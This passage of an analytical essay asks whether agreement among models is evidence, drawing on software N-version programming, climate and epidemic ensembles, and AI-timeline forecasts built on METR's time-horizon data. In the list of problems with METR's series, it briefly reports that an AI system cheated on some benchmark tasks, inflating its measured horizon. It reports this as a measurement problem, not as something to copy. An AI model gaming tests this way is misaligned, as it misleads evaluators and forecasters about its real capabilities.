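According to Weisberg, the models establish that a general pesticide favours the prey if predators and prey control each other's numbers in this way and nothing else interferes. Comparing models identifies this conditional statement, and the evidence for it comes from the past success of such equations in describing populations. Somebody still has to check whether a particular lake or field meets the conditions. The same is true of the growth equations for AI. Many models will show runaway growth if they assume that AI speeds up its own improvement strongly enough, but their agreement is not evidence that the feedback is that strong.

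Parker distinguishes three things that agreement might do in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011): show that a hypothesis is likely to be true, justify more confidence in it, or make the evidence for it more secure. For interesting predictions about the future climate, Parker found that agreement among the models of the time did none of these, at least by the arguments the paper considers. (Other evidence could still support the predictions.)

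The second possibility, more confidence, depends on how likely the models are to agree when they are wrong. Suppose a planner thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and three models are each right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and all three support the claim, its probability rises to 98 per cent. If they always err together, it rises only to 80 per cent, as it would with one model. Models that contain the same mistake can agree on a falsehood without any coincidence. People often feel that such agreement would be a remarkable coincidence, but the philosopher Margherita Harris considers this intuition misleading.

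Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that a new test should rule out an explanation that earlier tests left open, and that it need not be independent of them. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried other kinds of pollen in case the shape of the grains caused the movement, and powdered minerals in case living matter did. These experiments were nearly identical and could all have failed for the same reason, such as some effect of the water. But each ruled out another explanation, and together with many later experiments they supported the conclusion that the movement came from within the fluid.

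Another model is useful when it changes the assumption a critic doubts. If someone thinks a forecast of 2028 depends on unlimited electricity, running the same model with an electricity shortage would test that, while fitting another curve to the same data would not. If the forecast barely changes, it didn't depend on unlimited electricity.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this reasoning for Brown's experiments but doubts that it applies to most models. Brown's experiments and their explanation both concern the real world. When several epidemic models show that a measure will eradicate a disease, they show it only within the models. The measure's real effect can explain their agreement only if the models can detect such effects, just as a person's weight explains the reading on a scale only if the scale works. Harris argues that Schupbach's account fails when models make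 incompatible assumptions about the same system. This seriously limits the account's use for AI, because the models worth adding to a set are often those that disagree about what drives progress.

A model's past success can lend some support to its new predictions. Lehtinen argues in the *European Journal for Philosophy of Science* that agreement between models can connect a prediction to existing evidence by showing that the prediction and an already confirmed result depend on the same parts of a model. If a forecasting model predicted AI progress up to 2026 correctly because of its estimate of computing power, but its forecast for 2032 comes mainly from an assumption about automated research, the earlier success gives the 2032 forecast little support.

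### Averaging and comparing

Researchers can average several models to cancel errors that go in opposite directions, or compare them to find the assumption that causes a disagreement. Dethier, writing about climate models, suggests that the problem is relying on agreement between models, and that scientists can expect to learn more by using the same models in other ways.

Take the earlier forecasts of 2028, 2030 and 2038, and suppose that the third model, C, includes an electricity shortage that A and B leave out. The planner runs each model both ways. The original forecasts are in bold:

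| Forecasting model | Enough electricity | Electricity shortage |
|---|---|---|
| A | **2028** | 2035 |
| B | **2030** | 2036 |
| C | 2031 | **2038** |

Models A and C originally differed by ten years. With the same assumption about electricity, they differ by three, so the shortage accounts for the other seven. The average of the original forecasts, 2032, falls between the two columns. It happened to be right in the example, but it gives a planner no reason to look at power stations. Comparing the models under the same assumptions shows why electricity matters, and suggests preparing for both an early date with enough electricity and a later one without it.

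Which models to add depends on whether the planner wants to average their results or compare them. Averaging works best when the models' errors have as little in common as possible. For comparison, two models that differ in a single assumption are often more useful, because it is hard to tell which difference matters when models differ in everything. Comparison also requires access to the models themselves, since a planner who has only a published predicted date can't change an assumption and see how the date shifts.

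### What all the models leave out

Neither averaging forecasts from several models nor comparing them reveals a blind spot that all the models share. Each forecast is the truth plus a common error c plus the model's own error. Averaging many forecasts shrinks the models' own errors but leaves c unchanged, and subtracting one forecast from another cancels c.

Suppose none of the three models allows for a treaty that delays AI by four years, and the right answer is therefore 2036. The forecasts are still 2028, 2030 and 2038, and their spread and every entry in the electricity table are unchanged. Their average, 2032, is now four years too early, but the planner can't tell this from the models' output.

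Ord and colleagues give two historical examples of calculations that went wrong. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, which is far too young. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat, so other models built on the same physics would have omitted it too. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of at most eight megatons and got 15. They understood the underlying theory but had left out the contribution of lithium-7. A separate team might have caught that omission, but only if it had made its own list of the relevant reactions instead of checking the designers' calculations.

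Observations can reveal an error that several models share, if they come early enough. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a risk model also predicts smaller and more frequent disasters, which people can count. A model of catastrophic AI accidents might imply a certain number of minor ones each year, and a large mismatch with the observed number would show that something was wrong, though not what. They also suggest having one team try to estimate the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, and having the teams criticise each other's work in turn. The second team can look for causes that no existing model includes, but if its members have the same training as the modellers, they may overlook the same causes.

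## What happened when other fields relied on many models?

Software engineers, climate scientists and epidemiologists have all used several programs or models at once, hoping that each would make different mistakes. They could check the results against right answers, which people planning for advanced AI usually can't do. In all three fields the mistakes overlapped much more than they would have if they were independent, but combining the programs or models usually still helped.

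### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the 1970s, software engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams guard against bugs by writing several versions of a program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together on only one input in a million. The method was in use by the mid-1980s. Swedish State Railways controlled signals around Gothenburg with two programs, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed.

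*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether such failures are independent. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers gave them the same specification and told them not to discuss the project. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same errors from all of them. Finally, the researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

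Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. A shared university doesn't explain this, because two programs from Irvine failed on all 71 inputs where one Virginia program failed.

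Many students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the task's limited precision. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs.

### Why separate work isn't enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already worked out why this should happen, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the argument. Some inputs are hard for nearly everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on input x. If two teams work entirely separately, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

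P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Programs written separately can fail together more often than independence predicts. Suppose that 99 per cent of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, while each program has a 10 per cent chance of failing on each of the rest. A typical program then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Instead they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1², or one input in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. The failures are independent on any given input, but one program's failure is a sign that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

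The extra term can shrink or turn negative if the teams use different methods and so find different inputs hard. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an example from a reactor protection experiment. When a function in one program failed, it always gave a 1, and when the corresponding function in the other program failed, it always gave a 0. The first could fail only when the correct answer was 0 and the second only when it was 1, so they never failed together. Littlewood and colleagues therefore distinguish between letting teams differ by chance and forcing them to differ, for instance by requiring different programming languages or testing methods.

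### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an early advocate of N-version programming, and several former students attacked the experiment for years. They said it tested classroom programmers using a "casual programming process", and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, which used six programming languages, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

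In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, against 27 per cent in an earlier UCLA experiment, although they admitted that the UCLA inputs may have been unusually hard. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA group hadn't tested for independence. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left little room for the programs to differ. A later group led by NASA, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested 20 programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

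Knight and Leveson were right about independence, but the critics' objection about process had some merit. Bishop reports that a later flight-control project with stricter methods produced programs with fewer shared faults, and that an average trio of them was about 13 times as reliable as a single program, compared with about four times in the NASA experiment. Bishop also suspects that the anti-missile task was something of a worst case. Its specification combines many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition shows up only when the others are false. Because every program receives the same inputs, even unrelated errors tend to show up at the same time.

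Voting helped even in the original experiment. According to the reply, average failures fell from 700 per million inputs for single programs to 40 per million for trios, a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the trios would have averaged about one failure per million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have been right to use three programs but would have underestimated their failure rate about fortyfold. These figures are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

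In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed on the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The main cause was a geometry mistake in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Changing the agent or the programming language often made no difference, and 87 pairs of programs by different agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

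Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, but more than half of all the failures came from one bad program, which two good ones can easily outvote. Voting helped much less against the shared mistake. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a trio 419 times.

### Climate models and their relatives

A climate model simulates the atmosphere, ocean, ice and land. Research centres run dozens of these models on the same greenhouse gas emissions scenarios, and many reports average the results. But centres borrow parts of their models from one another. Norway's main model, for example, takes most of its atmosphere component from an American one, and Australian researchers have built on the British atmosphere model.

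In *Climate Model Genealogy* (2011), Masson and Knutti worked out these relationships without looking at the code. They compared the models' simulated temperature and rainfall patterns and grouped the most similar models into a family tree. Models from the same institution ended up near each other, as did successive versions of one model and models that used versions of the same atmosphere component. In a 2013 follow-up with Andrew Gettelman, they found that most next-generation models were closely tied to their predecessors.

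Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, estimated that 24 models carried as much information as about eight independent ones. In the formula for the effective number of models, an error correlation of only 0.09 is enough to cause this reduction. Models from different centres also shared similarities, so keeping one model per centre would not have solved the problem.

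A more refined remedy is to give less weight to models that resemble others. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A Climate Model Projection Weighting Scheme Accounting for Performance and Interdependence*, weight model i in proportion to:

exp(−Dᵢ²/σ_D²) / [1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ²/σ_S²)]

Dᵢ is model i's distance from observations, Sᵢⱼ is its distance from model j, and the sum covers every other model. The two σ values set how strict the scheme is. If three models fit the observations equally well, but two are copies of each other and the third is very different, each copy has a denominator of 2 and the third model has a denominator of about 1. Each copy therefore gets a quarter of the weight, and the third model gets half.

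Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) applied this scheme to 33 models. This lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century under high emissions from 4.1 to 3.7°C, mainly because several of the models that projected the most warming had also overestimated recent warming.

Similarity is an imperfect measure of dependence, though, because two models can also resemble each other by both being right. In their review *Model Dependence in Multi-Model Climate Ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) advise researchers to choose model weights for a particular question and test them on data not used to set the weights. Researchers can't yet check projections for 2100 against observations, so they often treat one model's projection as the truth and test whether the weighted combination of the other models predicts it. They have to leave out models closely related to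 the one treated as truth, because including them would make the test too easy. Even then, the test can't detect an error that all the models make.

Climate models have shared some errors. In the real Pacific, the main band of tropical rain lies north of the equator for most of the year. Tian and Dong (2020) found that three generations of models produced too much rain in a second band to the south. Wills, Dong and colleagues (2022) found that parts of the eastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean have cooled slightly since 1979, while the models generally show them warming. Researchers found these errors by comparing the models with satellite and ocean measurements rather than with each other.

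### Epidemic models with shared scenarios

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, asked several research teams to model the same four scenarios. In most rounds, the scenarios covered every combination of two uncertainties, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less infectious variant. Between four and nine teams took part in each round and projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) later compared the projections from 14 rounds with what happened.

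The teams discussed the scenarios together, then fitted their models and made their projections separately. The hub combined the projections mainly by averaging their probabilities with equal weights, leaving out the highest and lowest probabilities at each point. Averaging probabilities preserves disagreements between teams. If one team expects 100 to 200 admissions and another expects 800 to 900, the combined projection still includes both ranges, whereas averaging the ends of the ranges would give 450 to 550, which neither team expects.

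To judge the models fairly, Howerton and colleagues had to separate two sources of error. A projection can be wrong because its scenario didn't happen or because the model was wrong about what would follow. They first checked whether the true value of each uncertainty fell between the two values the scenarios assumed. It did for 14 of the 19 they could check. But variants that nobody had included invalidated the scenarios in half of the rounds, after an average of 22 weeks. The hub cancelled another round when Omicron appeared.

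The researchers then judged the models only on the scenarios closest to what happened, and only up to the week in which an unexpected variant became dominant. The combined projection came first on 19 of 42 measures (three per round), more often than any single model, and was among the top three on 39. It was also less overconfident. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the true figure about 80 per cent of the time, compared with only about 40 per cent for a typical single model. The true figure still fell outside the combined intervals roughly four times as often as it should have. The combined projection also correctly identified only 24 per cent of the periods in which the numbers were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning.

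In summer 2021, the scenarios had the right range for how infectious the Delta variant was, but the combined projection missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that this was because vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and people changed their behaviour when cases were low. Better scenarios for infectiousness would not have fixed that. On 43 per cent of the measures, the scenarios closest to reality didn't give the best projections, which suggests that the hub's projections were sometimes accurate even though the assumptions behind them were wrong.

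Climate scientists similarly separate errors in a model from errors in its inputs. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 past projections of global temperature with observations and found that 10 matched. When they corrected for differences between assumed and actual influences on the climate, such as emissions, 14 matched.

### Working alone, then conferring

An earlier study shows why teams should work alone first and talk afterwards. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) asked 16 groups to model four policies for reopening workplaces in an American county of 100,000 people. Each group submitted its projections separately, then saw everyone's results without names, so that nobody would defer to a famous team. After a discussion with an independent facilitator, the groups revised their work.

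The discussion exposed misunderstandings that looked like scientific disagreement. Every group should have reported 184 days of closure if workplaces stayed shut for the whole period, but their first answers varied widely because they had started counting on different dates. In the second round they all agreed. The groups still differed greatly on how many people would be infected, and the facilitator was not trying to make them agree about the disease itself. But they mostly ranked the policies in the same order, which may have been enough for a county official choosing between them. A typical model's uncertainty was less than half that of the combined result.

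The European COVID-19 Scenario Hub copied the American design in 2022. Its modellers and public health officials wrote four scenarios together and agreed on a common set of key assumptions, as *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs* describes. That makes the results easier to compare but risks a shared blind spot.

### Should better models count for more?

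The American hub gave its models equal weight. Bayesian model averaging instead weights each model by how well it predicted past data. With y for a future outcome, D for the data so far and Mₖ for model k, the combined forecast is:

P(y|D) = Σ P(y|Mₖ, D) × P(Mₖ|D)

The weight P(Mₖ|D) is proportional to the model's prior weight multiplied by the probability it assigned to the data. Suppose models A and B start with equal weights, and each week A assigns a probability of 0.5 to what then happens while B assigns 0.4. A's weight relative to B's grows by a factor of 1.25 a week, so A has 90 per cent of the weight after ten weeks and 99.9 per cent after 30.

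That would be right if one of the two models were true and each week brought independent evidence. But all epidemic models are simplifications, and a model that is wrong this week will probably be wrong in the same way next week. If A does better in quiet periods and B in surges, a long quiet period leaves B with almost no weight just before planners need it. Weather forecasters use a version of the method that reduces this problem. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005) choose the weights that would have made the combined forecast perform best over a recent period, so two imperfect models can both keep substantial weight.

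Weighting models equally ignores real differences in their quality, but it avoids the need to estimate weights. This helps when the models' track record is short or the models keep changing, as the hub's did from round to round. Howerton and colleagues didn't test weights based on past performance, so their results can't show which approach would have worked better.

Neither approach corrects for duplicate models. If two of three models are identical and all three predict equally well, Bayesian averaging with equal starting weights gives the copies two thirds of the total weight, just as a plain average does. Somebody has to reduce the copies' weight by hand or use a formula like the one for climate models.

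### Without outcomes to score

AI planners can copy the methods that don't depend on knowing the outcome. Masson and Knutti needed only the models' outputs to draw their family tree, and an analyst could similarly change the same inputs in several AI forecasting models and see which ones respond alike. The modelling hubs' routine also suits AI forecasting. A term like "automated AI research" could easily hide the kind of confusion that Shea and colleagues found in "days closed", so forecasters should agree on its meaning before they debate dates. The software experiments suggest also giving teams different methods or data, because people who only work separately still make mistakes on the same hard questions.

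Weighting models by past performance transfers much less well to AI risk. Forecasters can score predictions about benchmarks, company revenue or minor accidents, but a risk model could do well on all of these and still be wrong about catastrophe. Knight and Leveson's programs all passed 200 tests before their shared faults were discovered. The researchers suspected that ordinary testing catches one person's slip more easily than a misconception many people hold.

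The epidemic hub could also learn from its own omissions. After new variants repeatedly invalidated its scenarios, it began to include hypothetical variants, and its later scenarios remained valid for the whole period that could be checked. Planners may not get a chance to revise their scenarios after an AI catastrophe.

Rare failures are hard to measure even in software that engineers can test as often as they like. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99 per cent confidence in a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 4,600 consecutive trials without a failure. The same confidence that the yearly risk of AI catastrophe is below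 one in a thousand would take about 4,600 years without a catastrophe, even if the risk stayed constant.

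## How independent are the models that forecast AI progress?

Published forecasting models give dates from 2027 to the mid-2030s for AI that could take over AI research or most other intellectual work. They make different assumptions about what drives progress. The simplest extend a trend. Others add a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, or a shortage of computing power that weakens the loop. Some writers care less about such dates, because they expect people to take decades to put AI to use. A planner could learn a lot by comparing these structures, but the best-known forecasts share much of their data and several of their authors.

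### Extending METR's trend

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI systems. For each system, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the AI system needs.

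A forecaster who assumes steady doubling needs only three numbers: today's horizon H₀, the doubling time T, and the horizon H* at which AI could replace programmers. The wait is T × log₂(H*/H₀). Growing from 12 hours in February 2026 to 2,000 hours, a working year, takes 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes 131 days, AI reaches that horizon around October 2028.

The doubling time is estimated from data, but the task length that AI must reach is a guess. One of the two main forecasters for *AI 2027* put it at six weeks and the other at ten years. The method also doesn't model what causes progress, so the trend keeps rising even if chip factories stop expanding.

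### When AI speeds up AI research

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model was an early attempt to model what causes AI progress. It started from an estimate, based on comparisons with the brain, of how much computation it would take to train an AI system with human-level abilities. It then split AI research into many tasks and had AI automate them as training runs got larger and software more efficient. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), its original forecast was 2040, but newer data on computing power and software move that to the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, adds the wider economy. Investment buys computing power, which automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Its forecast with median settings is 2034.

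The feedback loop is easiest to see in a short equation. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI capability a company gets from each unit of computing power. Improvements get harder to find as S rises, so the growth rate of S equals research effort divided by S^β, where a larger β means that ideas run out faster. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, and research effort rises as S^λ. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. Putting the two together:

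growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

If λ exceeds β, each improvement adds more research effort than the next one needs, so growth speeds up. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If β is larger, growth slows even though AI does all the work. With λ − β = 0.2, each doubling of S takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, while with −0.2 it takes 15 per cent more. A small error in either exponent can therefore change the forecast from accelerating growth to slowing growth.

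The AI Futures Model, the successor to the models behind *AI 2027*, divides this process into stages. AI first takes over coding, on a date the model originally set by extending METR's trend. It then improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until it can replace human researchers. Finally, it improves itself. At the median settings of the December 2025 version, each doubling of research speed took 20 per cent longer than the last, so better taste alone was not enough for acceleration. But the doublings got shorter in 38 per cent of simulations, so the forecasters were unsure whether better taste alone would be enough.

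### When something else runs short

More researchers help less if they all need the same computers to run experiments. An eight-parameter model by Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), makes this explicit:

growth rate of S = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

L is human research labour, f is the share of tasks AI can do, and C is computing power. In the model, no task can substitute for another, so people still have to do the remaining share, 1 − f. Automating 90 per cent of tasks therefore makes labour at most ten times as productive. The exponent α reduces the gain further because labour is only one of two inputs.

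With computing power fixed, the model's parameter ranges rule out self-sustaining acceleration. Once AI does most tasks, the share left to people shrinks roughly as S^(−v), where v measures how fast capability turns into automation. The exponent corresponding to λ is therefore αv. Its largest allowed value is about 0.35 × 0.67 = 0.23, which is below the smallest allowed β of 0.3. Yet the model's median date for 99 per cent automation is 2032, because it also assumes fast growth in computing power. A planner can therefore accept a tight bottleneck and still expect most AI research to be automated early.

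Another bottleneck may lie outside AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines often doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would soon surpass experts in every other field. It might still have to collect data from laboratories, courts or hospitals. The AI Futures Model treats the step from AI research to other fields as more of the same research.

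Narayanan and Kapoor's slow-spread account, described earlier, covers what happens after an AI system exists. It gives no date for automated research and would still hold if that date were very early, because a hospital would still have to change its procedures, contracts and staff before a clever system changed what the hospital does.

### The two models behind *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* came with two timeline models. The first extended METR's horizon, at 80 per cent reliability, until it reached the level the forecasters thought a "superhuman coder" needed. It gave roughly equal weight to steady doubling and to a curve on which each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last. The second model, which the authors preferred, estimated when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks also made by METR. It then ran the same horizon calculation from that point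 and added several delays. Both models also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up research.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized both in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The shrinking-doublings curve has the same form as the OECD's fastest scenario. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, it reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

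The curve takes 29 months to go from a starting horizon of 15 minutes to a target of about 250 working hours, which is ten doublings. If AI could at first manage only 15-nanosecond tasks, reaching the target would take 36 more doublings, but they would add just 15 months. With a constant doubling time, they would add more than 13 years.

When someone ran the published code with the 15-nanosecond start, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035. So the shape of the curve determined the most likely date but not the whole forecast. The critique also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a time horizon of a few months.

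The second model offered little independent support because it contained the first. Its description included a curve fitted to the RE-Bench scores, but the code used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves.

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, conceded several errors, corrected a misleading graph and paid titotal $500, but stood by the main conclusion. They argued that someone who can do a 100-year task needs few new skills for a 1,000-year one, so doublings in task length should eventually get easier. They also thought it better to estimate important factors without data than to leave them out. Their revised models gave a 25 to 40 per cent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. They said this chance would be much lower without the accelerating curve, but still above 10 per cent.

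That reply reasonably defends the possibility of an early date, but the forecast still depends heavily on the curve. Later changes support titotal's point that a model's structure matters. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, the central date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI assistance has less effect before full automation, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. The group said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. An early date may still prove right, and in November 2026 the group returned to 2027 for different reasons.

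### Who uses whose data

The table lists the main inputs and authors of each forecasting model. A dash means no known use.

| Forecasting model | METR data | Epoch AI data | Surveys and staff reports | Authors or origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trend | Task lengths | – | – | METR |
| *AI 2027*, first model | Task lengths | – | – | Lifland and others |
| *AI 2027*, second model | Task lengths, RE-Bench | – | – | Lifland and others |
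| AI Futures Model, time-horizon version | Task lengths | Capabilities index, as a scale | – | Lifland, Kokotajlo, Halstead |
| AI Futures Model, coding-speed version | Study of programmers | Capabilities index | Anthropic staff | Lifland, Kokotajlo, Halstead |
| AI Futures Model, revenue version | – | Capabilities index | – | Lifland, Kokotajlo, Halstead |
| AI Futures update, November 2026 | Study of Anthropic | Capabilities index | Anthropic staff | The same three and three others |
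| METR's simpler model | – | Growth of computing power | Informal enquiries | Kwa, from the AI Futures Model |
| Davidson's model | – | – | – | Davidson, from earlier brain comparisons |
| *GATE* | – | Epoch AI's own estimates | – | Epoch AI, with Davidson's approach to training needs |
| Slow spread | – | – | – | Narayanan and Kapoor |

Kwa's model shows why listing the datasets behind each model is not enough to judge their independence. Kwa deliberately left out the time horizon because one parameter governing that trend could move the AI Futures Model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. But Kwa is also first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, built the simpler model from the AI Futures Model, and approximated that model's figures for computing power after 2030. Agreement between the two is therefore like agreement between a climate model and one derived from it.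 It is useful for showing that the extra 25 parameters matter less than one might fear, but it is weak evidence that the structure the models share is right.

The August 2026 update to the AI Futures Model is a harder case. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated the date of automated coding from three things: METR's time horizon, how much AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue. All three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they agreed "independently" and became somewhat more confident.

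The three methods use different raw data. For coding speed, Kokotajlo started from a twofold speed-up, assumed that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and set the endpoint at twentyfold. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to about May 2028. This calculation doesn't use METR's task lengths. But the same people chose the starting points and endpoints for all three methods, and all three run through one model with the same assumptions about computing power. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its authors might unconsciously have picked values that confirmed their views, though they tried to pick them before looking at the results. If the errors of the three methods had a correlation of 0.6, which is only a guess, the methods would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent models.

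### One wrong series, several wrong dates

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its task set, removed 15 and revised others. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In the earlier example, with 7.4 doublings to go, that change alone makes the date about eight months earlier, even though AI had not improved in the meantime.

The change soon affected the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, listing the new series first among its reasons. Newly tested AI systems also contributed, and Kokotajlo lowered his threshold for automated coding. METR considers the new tasks an improvement, so the revision may well have been right. But an error in the series would have shifted METR's trend, both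 *AI 2027* models, the time-horizon version of the AI Futures Model, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose forecast for the end of 2026 starts from the same series. A planner could have mistaken their agreement for five independent confirmations when all five relied on the same measurement.

How wrong could the series be? METR has already corrected one statistical mistake, which had raised the horizons of recent AI systems by up to a quarter, to judge from the cuts of up to 20 per cent in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). That is worth only about six weeks. Other problems are larger:

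- METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, which is reassuring. But the check could not cover the possibility that METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks.
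- Equal multiples may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so some of the fast early growth may say little about what comes next.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The gap equals 20 months of progress at the newer rate. METR endorsed neither figure.

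Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, gives a partial check on METR's time-horizon series. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the index also began rising faster in early 2024, so the faster pace is unlikely to come only from METR's choice of tasks. But it may not last. Companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) around then, and they can't keep multiplying its share of their computing power. If that expansion caused the faster pace, both series would slow.

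### What late 2026 can tell apart

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. It found that the scores of the company's AI systems on a combined index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8, and 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its assumptions about how hard the tests were. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed. It ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, but the public version leaves out the evidence for that.

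In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures to calculate an AI-caused speed-up of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, the chance of this was less than 4 per cent even in their most aggressive forecast. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

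The six methods give central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most of them start from METR's estimate, Anthropic's figures on automation, or people's own reports of how much AI helps them. If Anthropic's acceleration has been overestimated or is unusual, most of the dates are too early for the same reason. At the bottom of METR's wider range, 1.1, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of only 1.08. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others also revised their timelines after METR's report. These revisions add the judgement of several well-informed people, but they are not separate measurements.

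By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company credited the above-trend result of its Gemini 4 Argon system to computing power and organisational investment, which is consistent with a bottleneck model. One of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The two statements may refer to different months or kinds of help. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it rests on an index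 rather than a judgement.

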